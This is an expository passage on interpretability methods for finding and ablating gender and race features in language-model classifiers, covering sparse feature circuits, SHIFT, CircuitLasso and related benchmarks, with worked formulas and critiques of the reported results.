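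An SAE also greatly increases the number of units to search. For *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on three kinds of activation in every layer of the model, each with 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. Testing every feature separately on every text would take far too many runs, so they estimated each feature's effect instead.

### Estimating a unit's effect

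Let *F*(*x*) be a number computed from the model's output on text *x*, such as the score for "nurse". Let *u* be the value of a neuron or SAE feature on that text, and *u*′ its value on an edited version of the text. The indirect effect is the change in *F* when the auditor leaves the text alone and replaces *u* with *u*′:

IE = *F*(*x*, with *u* set to *u*′) − *F*(*x*).

Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for each unit. The estimate known as attribution patching multiplies the gradient, which is the rate at which *F* changes as *u* changes, by the size of the replacement:

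IE ≈ (∂*F*/∂*u*) × (*u*′ − *u*), with the gradient taken at *u*.

Two forward passes through the network, one for each text, give all the values of *u* and *u*′, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of units. If the auditor has no edited text, the auditor can set *u*′ to zero, and the formula then estimates the effect of ablating the unit.

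The estimate fails where the output doesn't change in proportion to *u*. Suppose *F* rises one-for-one with *u* until *u* reaches 1, then stays flat. If *u* is 2, setting it to zero lowers *F* by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. This could happen when a biography contains so many gender markers that one more or fewer doesn't change the output.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over *N* evenly spaced points between the two values:

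IE ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ (∂*F*/∂*u* at *u*′ + (*k*/*N*)(*u* − *u*′)) × (*u*′ − *u*), for *k* = 0, 1, …, *N* − 1.

Marks and colleagues use ten points. They print the sum without dividing by *N*, but the division is needed to put the estimate on the same scale as the effect. In the example, the points are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. The gradient is 1 at the five points below the ceiling and 0 at the other five. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by −2 gives the correct answer, −1.

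An experiment on 30 sentences that tested grammar compared the one-gradient and integrated-gradients estimates with exact effects. The one-gradient estimate was mostly accurate but too low for some early parts of the network, where integrated gradients did much better. Integrated gradients takes more computation because units that feed into one another need separate passes.

The auditor then averages each unit's effect over many texts and keeps the units whose average, ignoring its sign, exceeds a chosen threshold. The tenth word of one biography has no particular relation to the tenth word of another, so the auditor sums a unit's effects over all the words in each text before averaging over texts. The auditor estimates the effects of connections between units in the same way. The units and connections above their thresholds form a circuit, a subnetwork that is supposed to account for the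 behaviour. A lower threshold gives a more complete circuit but leaves more features for someone to read and label.

### A hundred features or 1,500 neurons

Marks and colleagues tested whether features make better circuits than neurons by studying how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the verb should be "does" because the subject is "athlete". They used four sentence structures and searched for circuits once among SAE features and once among neurons.

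To score a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and checked how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived. They call this faithfulness:

(*F* of the circuit − *F* with everything averaged) / (*F* of the full model − *F* with everything averaged).

A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every unit set to its average. Circuits built from SAE features and error terms explained most of the behaviour with fewer than 100 nodes, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Ablating only a few nodes from the feature circuits destroyed the behaviour, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

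The comparison is less favourable to the feature circuits than it looks because they could include error terms as nodes. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and the error term is the part it misses, here between 1% and 15% of the variance. A neuron is a single number, but an error term is a vector as wide as the whole layer, so counting each as one node gives the feature circuits an advantage. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the test without error terms. Removing the error terms for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer did limited damage, but removing them for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how much any circuit could explain.

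The error term can contain unlabeled gender information, which remains even after an auditor ablates every gender feature in the dictionary.

The average also hides variation. For the structure in the "athlete" example, Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to get a circuit small enough to annotate by hand. That circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

The case for features is stronger on readability. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety to rate how interpretable individual units were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen features 52.8. For the 30 units with the largest estimated effects in an occupation classifier trained on the biographies, the averages were 36.0 for neurons and 81.5 for features. Other people might have found both harder to read. One high-effect neuron responded to the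 beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly in sentences containing capital letters or numbers. The researchers couldn't tell whether it contributed more to gender or to occupation, which is the judgement a person has to make when using SHIFT, their method for removing gender from the classifier.

### Features that respond and features that matter

An auditor can rank SAE features by correlation, which measures how closely a feature's activation follows the protected attribute, or by attribution, which estimates how much the feature changes the output. Like probing, ranking by correlation can select a feature that the classifier ignores.

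Attribution has the opposite problem, because legitimate features change the output too. When the auditor estimates the effect of setting each feature to zero in the female nurse's biography, medical vocabulary has the largest effect (−1.00), followed by gender markers (−0.60) and the husband feature (−0.28). If the auditor instead compares the biography with a version that replaces "she" with "he", the estimated effect of medical vocabulary falls to zero, but so does that of the husband feature, because both versions mention the husband. Attribution finds only the features behind the contrast the auditor chooses, so a narrow contrast gives an incomplete list of gender features.

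Shan and Mueller compared the two rankings in two of Google's instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, to find out whether a model can lose a stereotype about a group and still recognize the group. In two of their five tasks, the model assigns a race or a gender to a name, and the correct answer is known. In two others, it assigns a race or a gender to a profession, where any consistent answer is a stereotype. In the fifth, it assigns a level of education to a profession, which is partly legitimate because some jobs require a degree.

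The experiments used 41 professions and 400 first names, with 50 names for each combination of four races and two genders. Each prompt listed eight names or professions, and the model had to write a label after each one. Most results come from the 9B model because it recognized the race of a name 94.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the 2B model.

For each task, the researchers ranked the SAE features in every layer by attribution and by correlation, and took the top 100 from each ranking. They also tested the features that appeared on both lists, and those on the attribution list only. In each test, they set the features to zero at the last token of each name or profession. The top 100 by attribution covered 75% to 85% of total attribution in most layers, but only about 30% in the first.

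They measured stereotyping by how far the model's labels for a profession depart from an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ *P*(*c*) log(*P*(*c*)/*R*(*c*)),

where *P*(*c*) is the share of labels in category *c* and *R*(*c*) is the reference share, here equal for every category. Their figures imply logarithms to base 2. With two genders, the score is 0 if the model calls a nurse female half the time and 1 if it always gives the same answer. With four races, the maximum is 2.

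These are the results for race and gender in the 9B model, averaged over professions:

| Task used to select features | Selection | Name accuracy | Stereotyping (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, no ablation | – | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race of names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race of names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race of names | On both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Race of names | Attribution only | 93.1% | 0.615 |
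| Race of professions | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Race of professions | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| Gender, no ablation | – | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender of names | Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender of names | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Gender of professions | Attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Gender of professions | Correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 |

Ablating the features selected by attribution on the race of names reduced racial stereotyping by 34% and name accuracy by two points. The equivalent ablation for gender reduced stereotyping by 6% without reducing accuracy. Selecting features by correlation worked much worse for race, and ablating the features on both lists nearly doubled the stereotyping score.

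The gender improvement was small, averaging 0.042 across 41 professions. Nearly all professions kept exactly the same score, and almost all of the improvement came from cook, which fell by 0.59, and chief executive and supervisor, which each fell by 0.54. For race, sheriff fell by 1.45 and engineer by 1.27, but janitor rose by 0.36 and carpenter by 0.26.

For education, the ranking reversed, and selecting features by correlation worked better than selecting them by attribution. The reference was the actual distribution of education levels in each profession, from US labour statistics. Ablating the features selected by correlation reduced the divergence from 1.692 to 1.172, or 31%, while ablating those selected by attribution increased it to 2.969, or 75%. The model had labelled teachers "Bachelor" 75% of the time and "Master" 25%, but after the attribution ablation it always answered "Bachelor".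 Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse", in which the model defaults to a common answer once it loses the features that distinguish professions. Attribution is therefore risky for an auditor when the task is partly legitimate, because the features with the largest effects include those needed to do the task.

### Are recognizing and stereotyping separate?

Shan and Mueller conclude that a model recognizes a group and stereotypes it through independent mechanisms. If so, an auditor could remove the stereotyping and keep the recognition. The race results support this. Ablating one set of features reduced stereotyping and left recognition almost intact. Ablating another set, selected by correlation on the race of professions, cut name accuracy by nearly 14 points and did not reduce stereotyping. If a single mechanism were responsible for both, you'd expect recognition and stereotyping to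 fall together. The ablation that reduced racial stereotyping by 34% also left the output's fluency nearly unchanged.

Other results from the same study weaken the conclusion. When the prompt asked for the label before the name or profession instead of after it, every race ablation increased racial stereotyping and substantially reduced name accuracy. A mechanism for racial stereotypes shouldn't depend on the label's position in the prompt. Shan and Mueller themselves describe race bias as deeply entangled with recognition, which is hard to reconcile with the two being independent.

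The features aren't very specific to the stereotype either. Ablating the features that attribution selected on the education task reduced gender stereotyping to 0.619, a larger improvement than ablating those selected for gender. Some of the most influential features for race and gender respond to dates, numbers, programming syntax and technical terms. Shan and Mueller interpret them as signs of formal or educated language that the model associates with certain groups. But the prompts are bare lists with strict formatting instructions, so some of these features may only help the model follow the format. Ablating features selected by attribution raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output is under another language model, by about 30% on average, and by 70.5% for features selected on the gender of professions.

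General damage to the model could look like reduced bias, because a model that labelled professions at random would score a perfect 0. The name task only partly guards against this, since an ablation could disrupt how the model processes professions without affecting how it processes names. Comparing each ablation with an ablation of 100 random features per layer would help settle this, but Shan and Mueller report no such control.

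They also tested more natural text, using 720 sentences where the model must work out who a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the correct answer goes against a gender stereotype. Ablating features chosen by attribution raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6% without reducing overall accuracy. This is good evidence that ablation can reduce reliance on stereotypes, but weak evidence for any particular way of choosing the features, because all four selections scored between 78.3% and 79.6%, a difference of about three sentences.

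The results also vary with model size. In the 2B model, attribution ablations reduced gender stereotyping by about 24% and racial stereotyping by less than 4%, roughly the reverse of the 9B result. An auditor therefore can't assume that because gender is easier to separate than race in one model, it will be in another.

The study also leaves open the case that matters most for biographies, where names and professions appear in the same text. It measures recognition on names and stereotyping on professions separately, so it doesn't show whether an occupation classifier can detect that a surgeon is a woman without lowering its score for "surgeon".

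### Attention heads

The search can also use larger units, such as attention heads. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head copies information from some positions in the input to others. Vig and colleagues tested heads as well as neurons. There are far fewer heads than neurons or SAE features, so testing every head is practical, but each one can carry many features at once.

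Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, searched the attention heads of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "A photo of a lawyer". The image's final representation is a sum of contributions from the individual parts of the network, so you can compare one head's contribution with the captions for two occupations and see which caption it matches more closely, and by how much.

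One method takes images that go against the model's stereotypes, such as images of female lawyers, and compares the ones the model got wrong with the ones it got right. Heads that contribute more in the wrong cases probably carry gender, and heads that contribute more in the right cases probably carry occupation. The auditor needs gender and occupation labels to tell which images go against the stereotype and which the model misclassified.

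On artificially generated images of people at work, the smallest of three CLIP models had an average accuracy gap of 74.0 points between women and men in its ten most biased occupations. Replacing the output of the gender heads with its average reduced the gap to 43.9 points. Yeo and colleagues then strengthened visual features that distinguish the occupations, such as equipment, in the occupation heads, which reduced the gap to 10.0. The second step alone would have reduced it to 18.2, so most of the improvement came from adding legitimate information rather than removing gender information.

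They also applied both steps to randomly chosen heads, and the gap still fell to 30.5. Locating the right heads helped, but a large reduction was possible without it. This makes the lack of a random control in Shan and Mueller's study more of a concern.

In a task where CLIP confuses land birds with water birds because of the background, Yeo and colleagues found that one head represented the background and another represented its association with the type of bird. Ablating the second head barely affected the model's ability to name the background. For gender and occupation, however, they found that the same heads represented both gender and its association with occupations. Ablating a whole head therefore removes both, so an auditor who wants to keep one of them has to search for separate directions inside the head.

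## Removing the signal by ablating sparse features

Once an auditor has a list of SAE features that influence a classifier, the simplest repair is to set the unwanted ones to zero. Marks and colleagues built SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) around this idea. A person reads each influential feature, and the auditor ablates those unrelated to the task.

Unlike most other methods, SHIFT doesn't need labelled examples in which the unwanted signal points to the wrong answer, such as biographies of male nurses. The auditor also doesn't have to know in advance that gender is the problem, because a feature for "she" will look irrelevant to anyone who reads it.

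### Male professors and female nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on the biographies dataset. Their training set, which they call the ambiguous set, contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts profession perfectly. A classifier can therefore be equally accurate on this set whether it relies on gender or on evidence of the profession, such as publishing research. The test set is balanced, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

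They froze Pythia-70M, averaged the activations at the end of its second-to-last layer over all the words of each biography, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They then searched for a circuit that accounts for the probability of the correct label, and found one with 67 features. Many detect gendered pronouns or names, and a few respond to nursing or to science and academia.

The researchers then judged whether each of the 67 features was relevant to the task. For each one, they looked at the passages of general web text that activate it most and the words whose probability changes most when it is missing. One feature responds to words about women in women's biographies and makes "husband" and "née" more likely, so they ablated it. They kept another that responds to "RN" and "nurse". In all, they judged 55 features irrelevant and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they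 retrained the linear classifier on the ambiguous set, using activations from the ablated model.

Those two features are easy to judge. A feature for maternity care would be harder, because it is evidence of nursing and probably also more active in women's biographies. Ablating it removes legitimate information, but keeping it gives some female nurses an advantage over men who do the same job on another ward. The judge can only keep or ablate each feature, and SHIFT has no rule for features that carry information about both gender and profession.

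Race would probably produce more of these cases than gender. A reader can easily recognize a feature for "she", but the race feature that Ahsan and Wallace found in hospital notes also responded to preterm labour and gunshot wounds. Careful judges could disagree about whether that feature is relevant to a medical prediction.

### The results

These are the results for Pythia-70M on the balanced set, in per cent. The last column is the average accuracy for male nurses and female professors, the two groups missing from the training data. It can be calculated from the first two columns, as explained below.

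| Method | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy | Male nurses and female professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 91.1 |
| Best 55 neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 52.3 |
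| Best 55 features, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 84.2 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 93.6 |

The original classifier misclassifies three out of four male nurses and female professors. SHIFT corrects most of those errors without using labelled examples of either group, and retraining brings the classifier's performance close to that of one trained on balanced data.

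Concept bottleneck probing instead limits the classifier to a list of chosen concepts. Marks and colleagues chose 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and took the model's activations for each. They then measured each biography's similarity to every keyword and trained a linear classifier on those similarities alone. This needs no SAE, but someone must be able to name the legitimate evidence in advance. It also left more gender dependence than SHIFT did. This may be because the model's directions for words like "nurse" already lean towards "female", so even a list of legitimate words would let in some gender information.

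The researchers also ablated as many randomly chosen features as SHIFT removes, and the scores barely moved (61.8, 87.5 and 24.4). This shows that the improvement doesn't come from damaging the model in general, but the control is lenient. In each of these dictionaries, fewer than half the features were active at all on a sample of 512 tokens, so ablating many of the random picks may have had no effect. Choosing random features from those active on biographies would have been a stricter test.

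Marks and colleagues compare the human's choices with the 55 circuit features that had the most effect on gender accuracy, measured with balanced labels. Both selections give a profession accuracy of 88.5%, which they take as a sign that the human picked well. But any two selections of 55 features from the same 67 share at least 43, so similar results were likely. The worst-group accuracy for the label-based selection is also puzzling. If the four groups are equal in size, the other two figures for that selection imply that every group should score at least about 68%, yet the table gives 62.9%. Unequal groups, separate runs or a misprint could each explain this. Whatever the explanation, the 13-point gap between the human's worst-group accuracy and the label-based one is weak evidence that human judgement is better.

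### What the gender column measures

The classifier outputs only "professor" or "nurse". To fill in the gender column, Marks and colleagues scored the same answers a second time, counting "professor" as a guess of "male" and "nurse" as a guess of "female".

Let *s* be the average accuracy on the two groups seen in training and *r* the average accuracy on the two reversed groups. When the classifier gets a male nurse wrong, it calls him a professor, which counts as correct for gender. So

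profession accuracy = (*s* + *r*)/2

agreement with gender = (*s* + 1 − *r*)/2.

Subtracting the second from the first gives *r* = profession accuracy − agreement with gender + 0.5, which gives the last column of the table. Likewise, *s* − *r* = 2 × agreement with gender − 1. This difference is the average of two true-positive-rate gaps, one favouring men among professors and the other favouring women among nurses. It is 8 points for SHIFT and 4 points after retraining.

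The gender column therefore measures outcomes. A value near 50 means that the classifier's errors no longer follow the stereotype on average, but gender may still be readable from the activations. The original classifier scores 87.4 and the one trained on balanced data scores 49.4, even though both use the same activations from the same frozen model.

The average can also hide gaps that point in opposite directions. If the classifier were more accurate for men than for women by the same amount in both occupations, the two gaps would cancel and the gender column would show 50. Worst-group accuracy would at least show that the classifier did badly on some group.

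### Why the neuron version failed

Marks and colleagues also meant to run SHIFT on neurons, but the method requires a person to interpret the units, and they found essentially none of the neurons interpretable. One neuron was active on words that start with a capital letter and negative on many other words with no common theme they could identify. Instead of relying on human judgement, they used the balanced labels to choose the 55 neurons with the largest effect on gender accuracy. This gave the neurons an advantage, because SHIFT doesn't use those labels.

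Ablating neurons still worked much worse than ablating sparse features. After the neurons were ablated, the classifier correctly labeled 98.7% of male professors and female nurses but only 52.3% of female professors and male nurses. The neurons that matter most for gender also help with profession, as in the two-neuron example.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to neurons because it uses 55 neurons and 55 features. In the grammar experiments, neuron circuits needed far more units than feature circuits, so 55 neurons probably cover a smaller part of the gender signal. An auditor could ablate more neurons, but would lose more occupational information with each one.

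### What retraining tests

Retraining on the ambiguous set is a useful test of the ablation because that data caused the original problem. Every man in it is still a professor, so if the ablation had left pronouns easy to read, training would have rewarded the new linear classifier for using them again. Instead, agreement with gender fell from 54.0 to 52.0, which suggests that no gender signal strong enough to compete with the occupational one remained after the ablation.

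A weaker signal could survive unnoticed. Suppose the ablated activations yield two independent measurements, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. The first averages +2 for professors and −2 for nurses. The second is the remaining gender signal, which averages +0.5 for men and −0.5 for women. A probe could predict gender from the second measurement with 69% accuracy. The best linear classifier for the ambiguous set gives the first measurement four times the weight of the second. On balanced data, it correctly classifies 98.0% of people in the groups seen in training and 96.6% of those in the reversed groups. Its predictions match gender 50.7% of the time, which is so close to the 50% expected by chance that almost any auditor would call the classifier clean.

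If the two occupations are harder to tell apart, so that the first measurement averages only +0.7 and −0.7, the classifier relies more on the gender signal because the first measurement is less informative. The gender signal itself is unchanged. Accuracy is now 80.5% for the groups seen in training and 61.0% for the reversed groups.

| | Easy pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gender readable by a probe | 69% | 69% |
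| Agreement with gender | 50.7% | 59.8% |
| Gap between usual and reversed groups | 1.5 points | 19.5 points |

Professors and nurses are easy to tell apart because one group writes about dissertations and the other about patients, so a retrained classifier can rely almost entirely on occupational words. A leftover gender signal of the same strength would matter more for surgeons and nurses, who share hospitals, patients and much of their vocabulary. The invented figure of 69% for the leftover signal is also plausible, since De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender correctly 65% to 68% of the time from biographies without names and gendered words.

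Retraining also tests only for signals that a linear classifier can use. The researchers retrained only the linear layer, so the result may not hold if a team later trains the whole model or feeds the activations to a more flexible classifier.

### A larger model

In a revision published in 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a model about 30 times the size. Its circuit had 46 features, and they judged all but three irrelevant. SHIFT again lowered agreement with gender, from 81.9% to 51.5%. But profession accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, and accuracy for the worst group was 50.0%, which is chance level.

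The equations above imply that the two reversed groups averaged 74.5%, so if one scored 50%, the other scored about 99%. A classifier that still relied on gender would do badly on both. More likely, the ablation shifted all the scores in one direction, so the classifier chose one occupation too often for men and women alike. Retraining can correct this by moving the cutoff, and it raised profession accuracy to 95.0% and worst-group accuracy to 92.9%. An auditor can therefore see a good gender score straight after ablation even when the classifier is too inaccurate to use.

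In the same model, concept bottleneck probing reached 90.2% profession accuracy, with 86.7% for the worst group. It scored far higher than SHIFT without retraining and about five points lower than SHIFT with retraining, so the case for sparse features over a list of 20 keywords is weaker here than in Pythia-70M. Ablating neurons worked even less well than in Pythia-70M. Ablating the best 43 neurons lowered profession accuracy to 65.1% and left the worst group at 5.6%.

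### Ten word features do most of the work

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a replication that suggests removing gender from this classifier doesn't take much skill. The post separates the 55 ablated features into two sets. Ten belong to the embedding, the first stage of the model, where each word's activations depend on that word alone. The other 45 come from later stages, where the model has combined words with their context.

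| Features ablated in Pythia-70M, without retraining | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The 45 others | 84% | 58.5% |

The ten embedding features account for nearly the whole improvement. That makes sense, because later layers compute their gender features from the words and have less to work with when "she" is gone. But an embedding feature can do little more than recognize particular words, so an SAE that had learned nothing about context would do almost as well on this test as a good one.

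The post also tested a method without the SAE. It deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the ambiguous set, then trained a linear classifier on the model's first layer. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group, which matches SHIFT with retraining. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, however, deleting the words gave only 86.5%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining. A classifier trained directly on averaged embeddings from another language model reached 92.7% after the deletion, so the task hardly requires a language model.

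The post concludes that the dataset is too simple to validate SHIFT, and it explicitly doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. That seems right. Deleting gendered words is the same repair that De-Arteaga and colleagues tried across 28 occupations, where the gaps still followed each occupation's gender balance. For an auditor, this means a repair can pass the professor-and-nurse test and leave that pattern largely in place. The test doesn't measure how a classifier treats men and women in the other 26 occupations, or in any pair that shares more vocabulary.

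### Turning SHIFT into a benchmark

A person can read every feature to audit one classifier, but not to compare hundreds of SAEs. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the features instead. They used the removal of gender to test the quality of SAEs, because a good SAE should let you remove one concept and leave the others alone.

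They rank features by effect on the biased classifier and show the judge, for each feature, the five passages that activate it most and the five words it promotes most. The judge rates how strongly the feature relates to each concept, from 0 to 4. The procedure then ablates the high-ranking features that the judge considers unrelated to profession, and computes

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy when trained on the right concept − accuracy before).

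On the Pythia-70M results above, this formula gives SHIFT a score of 0.86 ((88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9)), concept bottleneck probing 0.69 and the 55 neurons 0.44. The ten embedding features alone would score 0.76. Because the formula uses average accuracy, the human's 55 features and those chosen with balanced labels get the same score, despite their different worst-group accuracies. An auditor who uses this score should also report worst-group accuracy.

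The language model's judgments agree only moderately with human ratings. Karvonen and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, the model and the human raters agreed on 72% of features for gender and 79% for profession. The researchers had also adjusted the model's instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples, so agreement on new features may be lower.

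When the judge made a mistake, it was usually to rate a feature as unrelated to a concept when it was related. This is harmful in SHIFT because a nursing feature that the judge fails to recognize gets ablated, so the researchers counted any rating of 1 or more as related. The SAEs compared similarly with and without the judge, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81. This supports skipping the judge in a benchmark, but it is little evidence that an auditor can skip it. The version without a judge picks features with a probe trained to detect gender, which requires the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to do without.

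Karvonen and colleagues ran the test on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with a second dataset of Amazon product reviews. In Gemma-2-2B they ablated up to 50 features from a single layer. Two newer types of SAE, TopK and JumpReLU, did better than the standard type. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, and JumpReLU zeroes any feature below a learned threshold. Both did best with between 20 and 100 active features per token. With either type, one SAE was enough for good results, whereas Marks and colleagues had used SAEs throughout the model.

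On average, the SAEs had reached 85% of their final score after a tenth of their training. You would expect this if the score depends mostly on finding features for very common words such as "she", which an SAE should learn early.

The same paper introduces a second test, targeted probe perturbation, which doesn't require two labels that coincide. The experimenter trains a separate probe for each of several classes, ablates the features that matter most for one class, and measures how each probe's accuracy changes. Only the probe for that class should become less accurate. If removing the "nurse" features also lowered the "surgeon" probe's accuracy, the SAE would have failed to separate the two. This test is closer to what an auditor of 28 occupations needs, but it measures separation between task labels and includes a protected attribute only if someone supplies one as a class.

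Neither test determines how many features to ablate. Karvonen and colleagues raised the number until differences between SAEs became statistically significant. They found that larger models needed more features ablated, and they call choosing the best number an open problem. According to the Alignment Forum post, later benchmarks, including the SAEBench suite, use more complex datasets and show promising results, but their settings are still fairly artificial.

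### Dictionaries trained for the subject

General-purpose SAEs learn the features that are common in general text and miss rarer ones. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, addressed this by continuing to train existing SAEs on text from the subject of interest. For the biographies, they used a search model and five starting examples to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from Pythia's training data, then trained the SAEs at every layer on it. They report that replacing the general SAEs with these on the same professor-and-nurse task increased worst-group accuracy by 12.5%.

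The method is promising for an auditor because gender cues other than pronouns, such as the name of a women's college, are rarer, and a general dictionary may have no feature for them. But the experiment doesn't isolate that benefit. Muhamed and colleagues used balanced labels instead of a human judge to choose which features to ablate. They ranked features by their effect on gender accuracy, tried ablating between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on held-out data. The result shows how well a dictionary can work for someone who already has labeled biographies of male nurses and female professors. It doesn't show that a person reading the features would choose as well, and anyone with those labels could train a classifier on balanced data instead.

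### A cheaper search

The circuit search becomes expensive in large models. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace it with a form of regression and call the method CircuitLasso. For the biographies, they record the SAE features of one layer and fit a linear model that predicts the label from them. The fit minimizes

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights),

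where a larger λ forces more of the weights to zero. A person reads the features with the largest weights and picks out those that correlate with gender. The auditor sets those to zero and, if desired, retrains the classifier on the ambiguous set.

In the table, each accuracy pair gives profession accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second. Run times include retraining.

| Model | Method | Features selected | Run time | Before retraining | After retraining |
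|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT | 49 | 356 s | 88.5 / 76.0 | 93.1 / 89.0 |
| Pythia-70M | CircuitLasso | 41 | 62 s | 90.5 / 75.8 | 94.2 / 88.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT | 65 | 477 s | 72.8 / 43.7 | 94.2 / 92.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CircuitLasso | 55 | 73 s | 77.5 / 50.5 | 95.1 / 92.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SHIFT | 71 | 1,056 s | 77.1 / 67.9 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CircuitLasso | 59 | 125 s | 81.5 / 69.8 | 96.9 / 91.5 |

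CircuitLasso takes between a sixth and an eighth of the time the other method takes and is about as accurate. Yin and colleagues claim only that it is faster and treat any gain in accuracy as a side benefit. They are right to be cautious. After retraining, both methods sometimes score higher than the classifier trained on balanced data, which is supposed to be the upper limit (93.0%, 95.1% and 95.7% in the three models), so differences of about a point are probably noise.

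Yin and colleagues report the same SHIFT accuracies for Pythia-70M as Marks and colleagues, although they list 49 features instead of 55. The accuracies appear to come from the earlier paper and not from a new run. The gender figures match too, but Yin and colleagues describe them as how well gender can be predicted from the classifier's internal representation, while Marks and colleagues computed them from its output. If the new description were right, SHIFT would have made gender almost unreadable from the representation, which nobody has shown in these experiments.

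When several features carry the same information, this kind of regression tends to keep one and give the rest a weight of zero. Every gender feature predicts the label in the ambiguous set, so the regression could leave some of them off the list that a person reviews, and retraining would then pick them up again. The high accuracies after retraining show no sign of this for professors and nurses, but it might happen with a harder pair of occupations. Shan and Mueller's mixed results showed that neither ranking by association nor ranking by effect is better in general.

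The run times exclude the time people spend reading features. In the largest model, CircuitLasso saves about 15 minutes of computing. At one minute per feature, reading its 59 features takes about an hour, so reading takes most of the time with either method. The reading task is also narrower than in SHIFT, because the reader looks for features that correlate with gender and must know beforehand what to look for.

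Simpler methods also catch up as the model grows. In Gemma-2-9B, concept bottleneck probing reached 94.7% accuracy, with a worst-group accuracy of 91.5%, and a probe limited to a few SAE features reached 95.0%, with a worst-group accuracy of 91.0%. Neither method required a circuit. The two occupations are easy to tell apart, and a large model contains so much legitimate evidence about them that almost any method of steering the classifier towards that evidence succeeds.

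## What feature ablation leaves behind

Setting the SAE features labelled "gender" to zero removes the gender signal from a classifier only if those features contain all of it. Usually some of the signal is elsewhere, and its location determines which test will find it.

### The part the dictionary misses

Because an SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, the full equation for an activation vector *x* is

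*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*,

where each *f* is a feature's activation, each *v* is its direction, *b* is a constant and *ε* is the reconstruction error. An auditor who ablates feature 1 subtracts *f*₁*v*₁ and leaves everything else in place, including *ε*. In the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues used for SHIFT, *ε* held 1% to 15% of the variance.

A signal can be fully readable even if it accounts for only a small share of the variance. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed among women's biographies and among men's, with the same standard deviation in both groups. Its AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the difference between the two means divided by that standard deviation, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*.

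| Measurement | Difference between groups | Standard deviation within a group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 3 | 1 | 0.98 |
| A tenth of the difference, same noise | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| A tenth of the difference, a tenth of the noise | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.98 |

If the groups are equal in size, the total variance is 3.25 in the first row (1 from noise and 2.25 from the difference between groups) and 0.0325 in the last. The component keeps the entire signal with a hundredth of the variance. To use it, a classifier needs a weight ten times as large. Training may discourage this if it penalizes large weights, but rescaling the activations removes that protection.

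Some evidence suggests that real error terms contain useful information. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, once on the original activations and once on an SAE's reconstruction of them, which leaves out the error term. They reported in a post that using the reconstruction lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.0018 on new examples from familiar datasets, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar datasets and styles of prompt.

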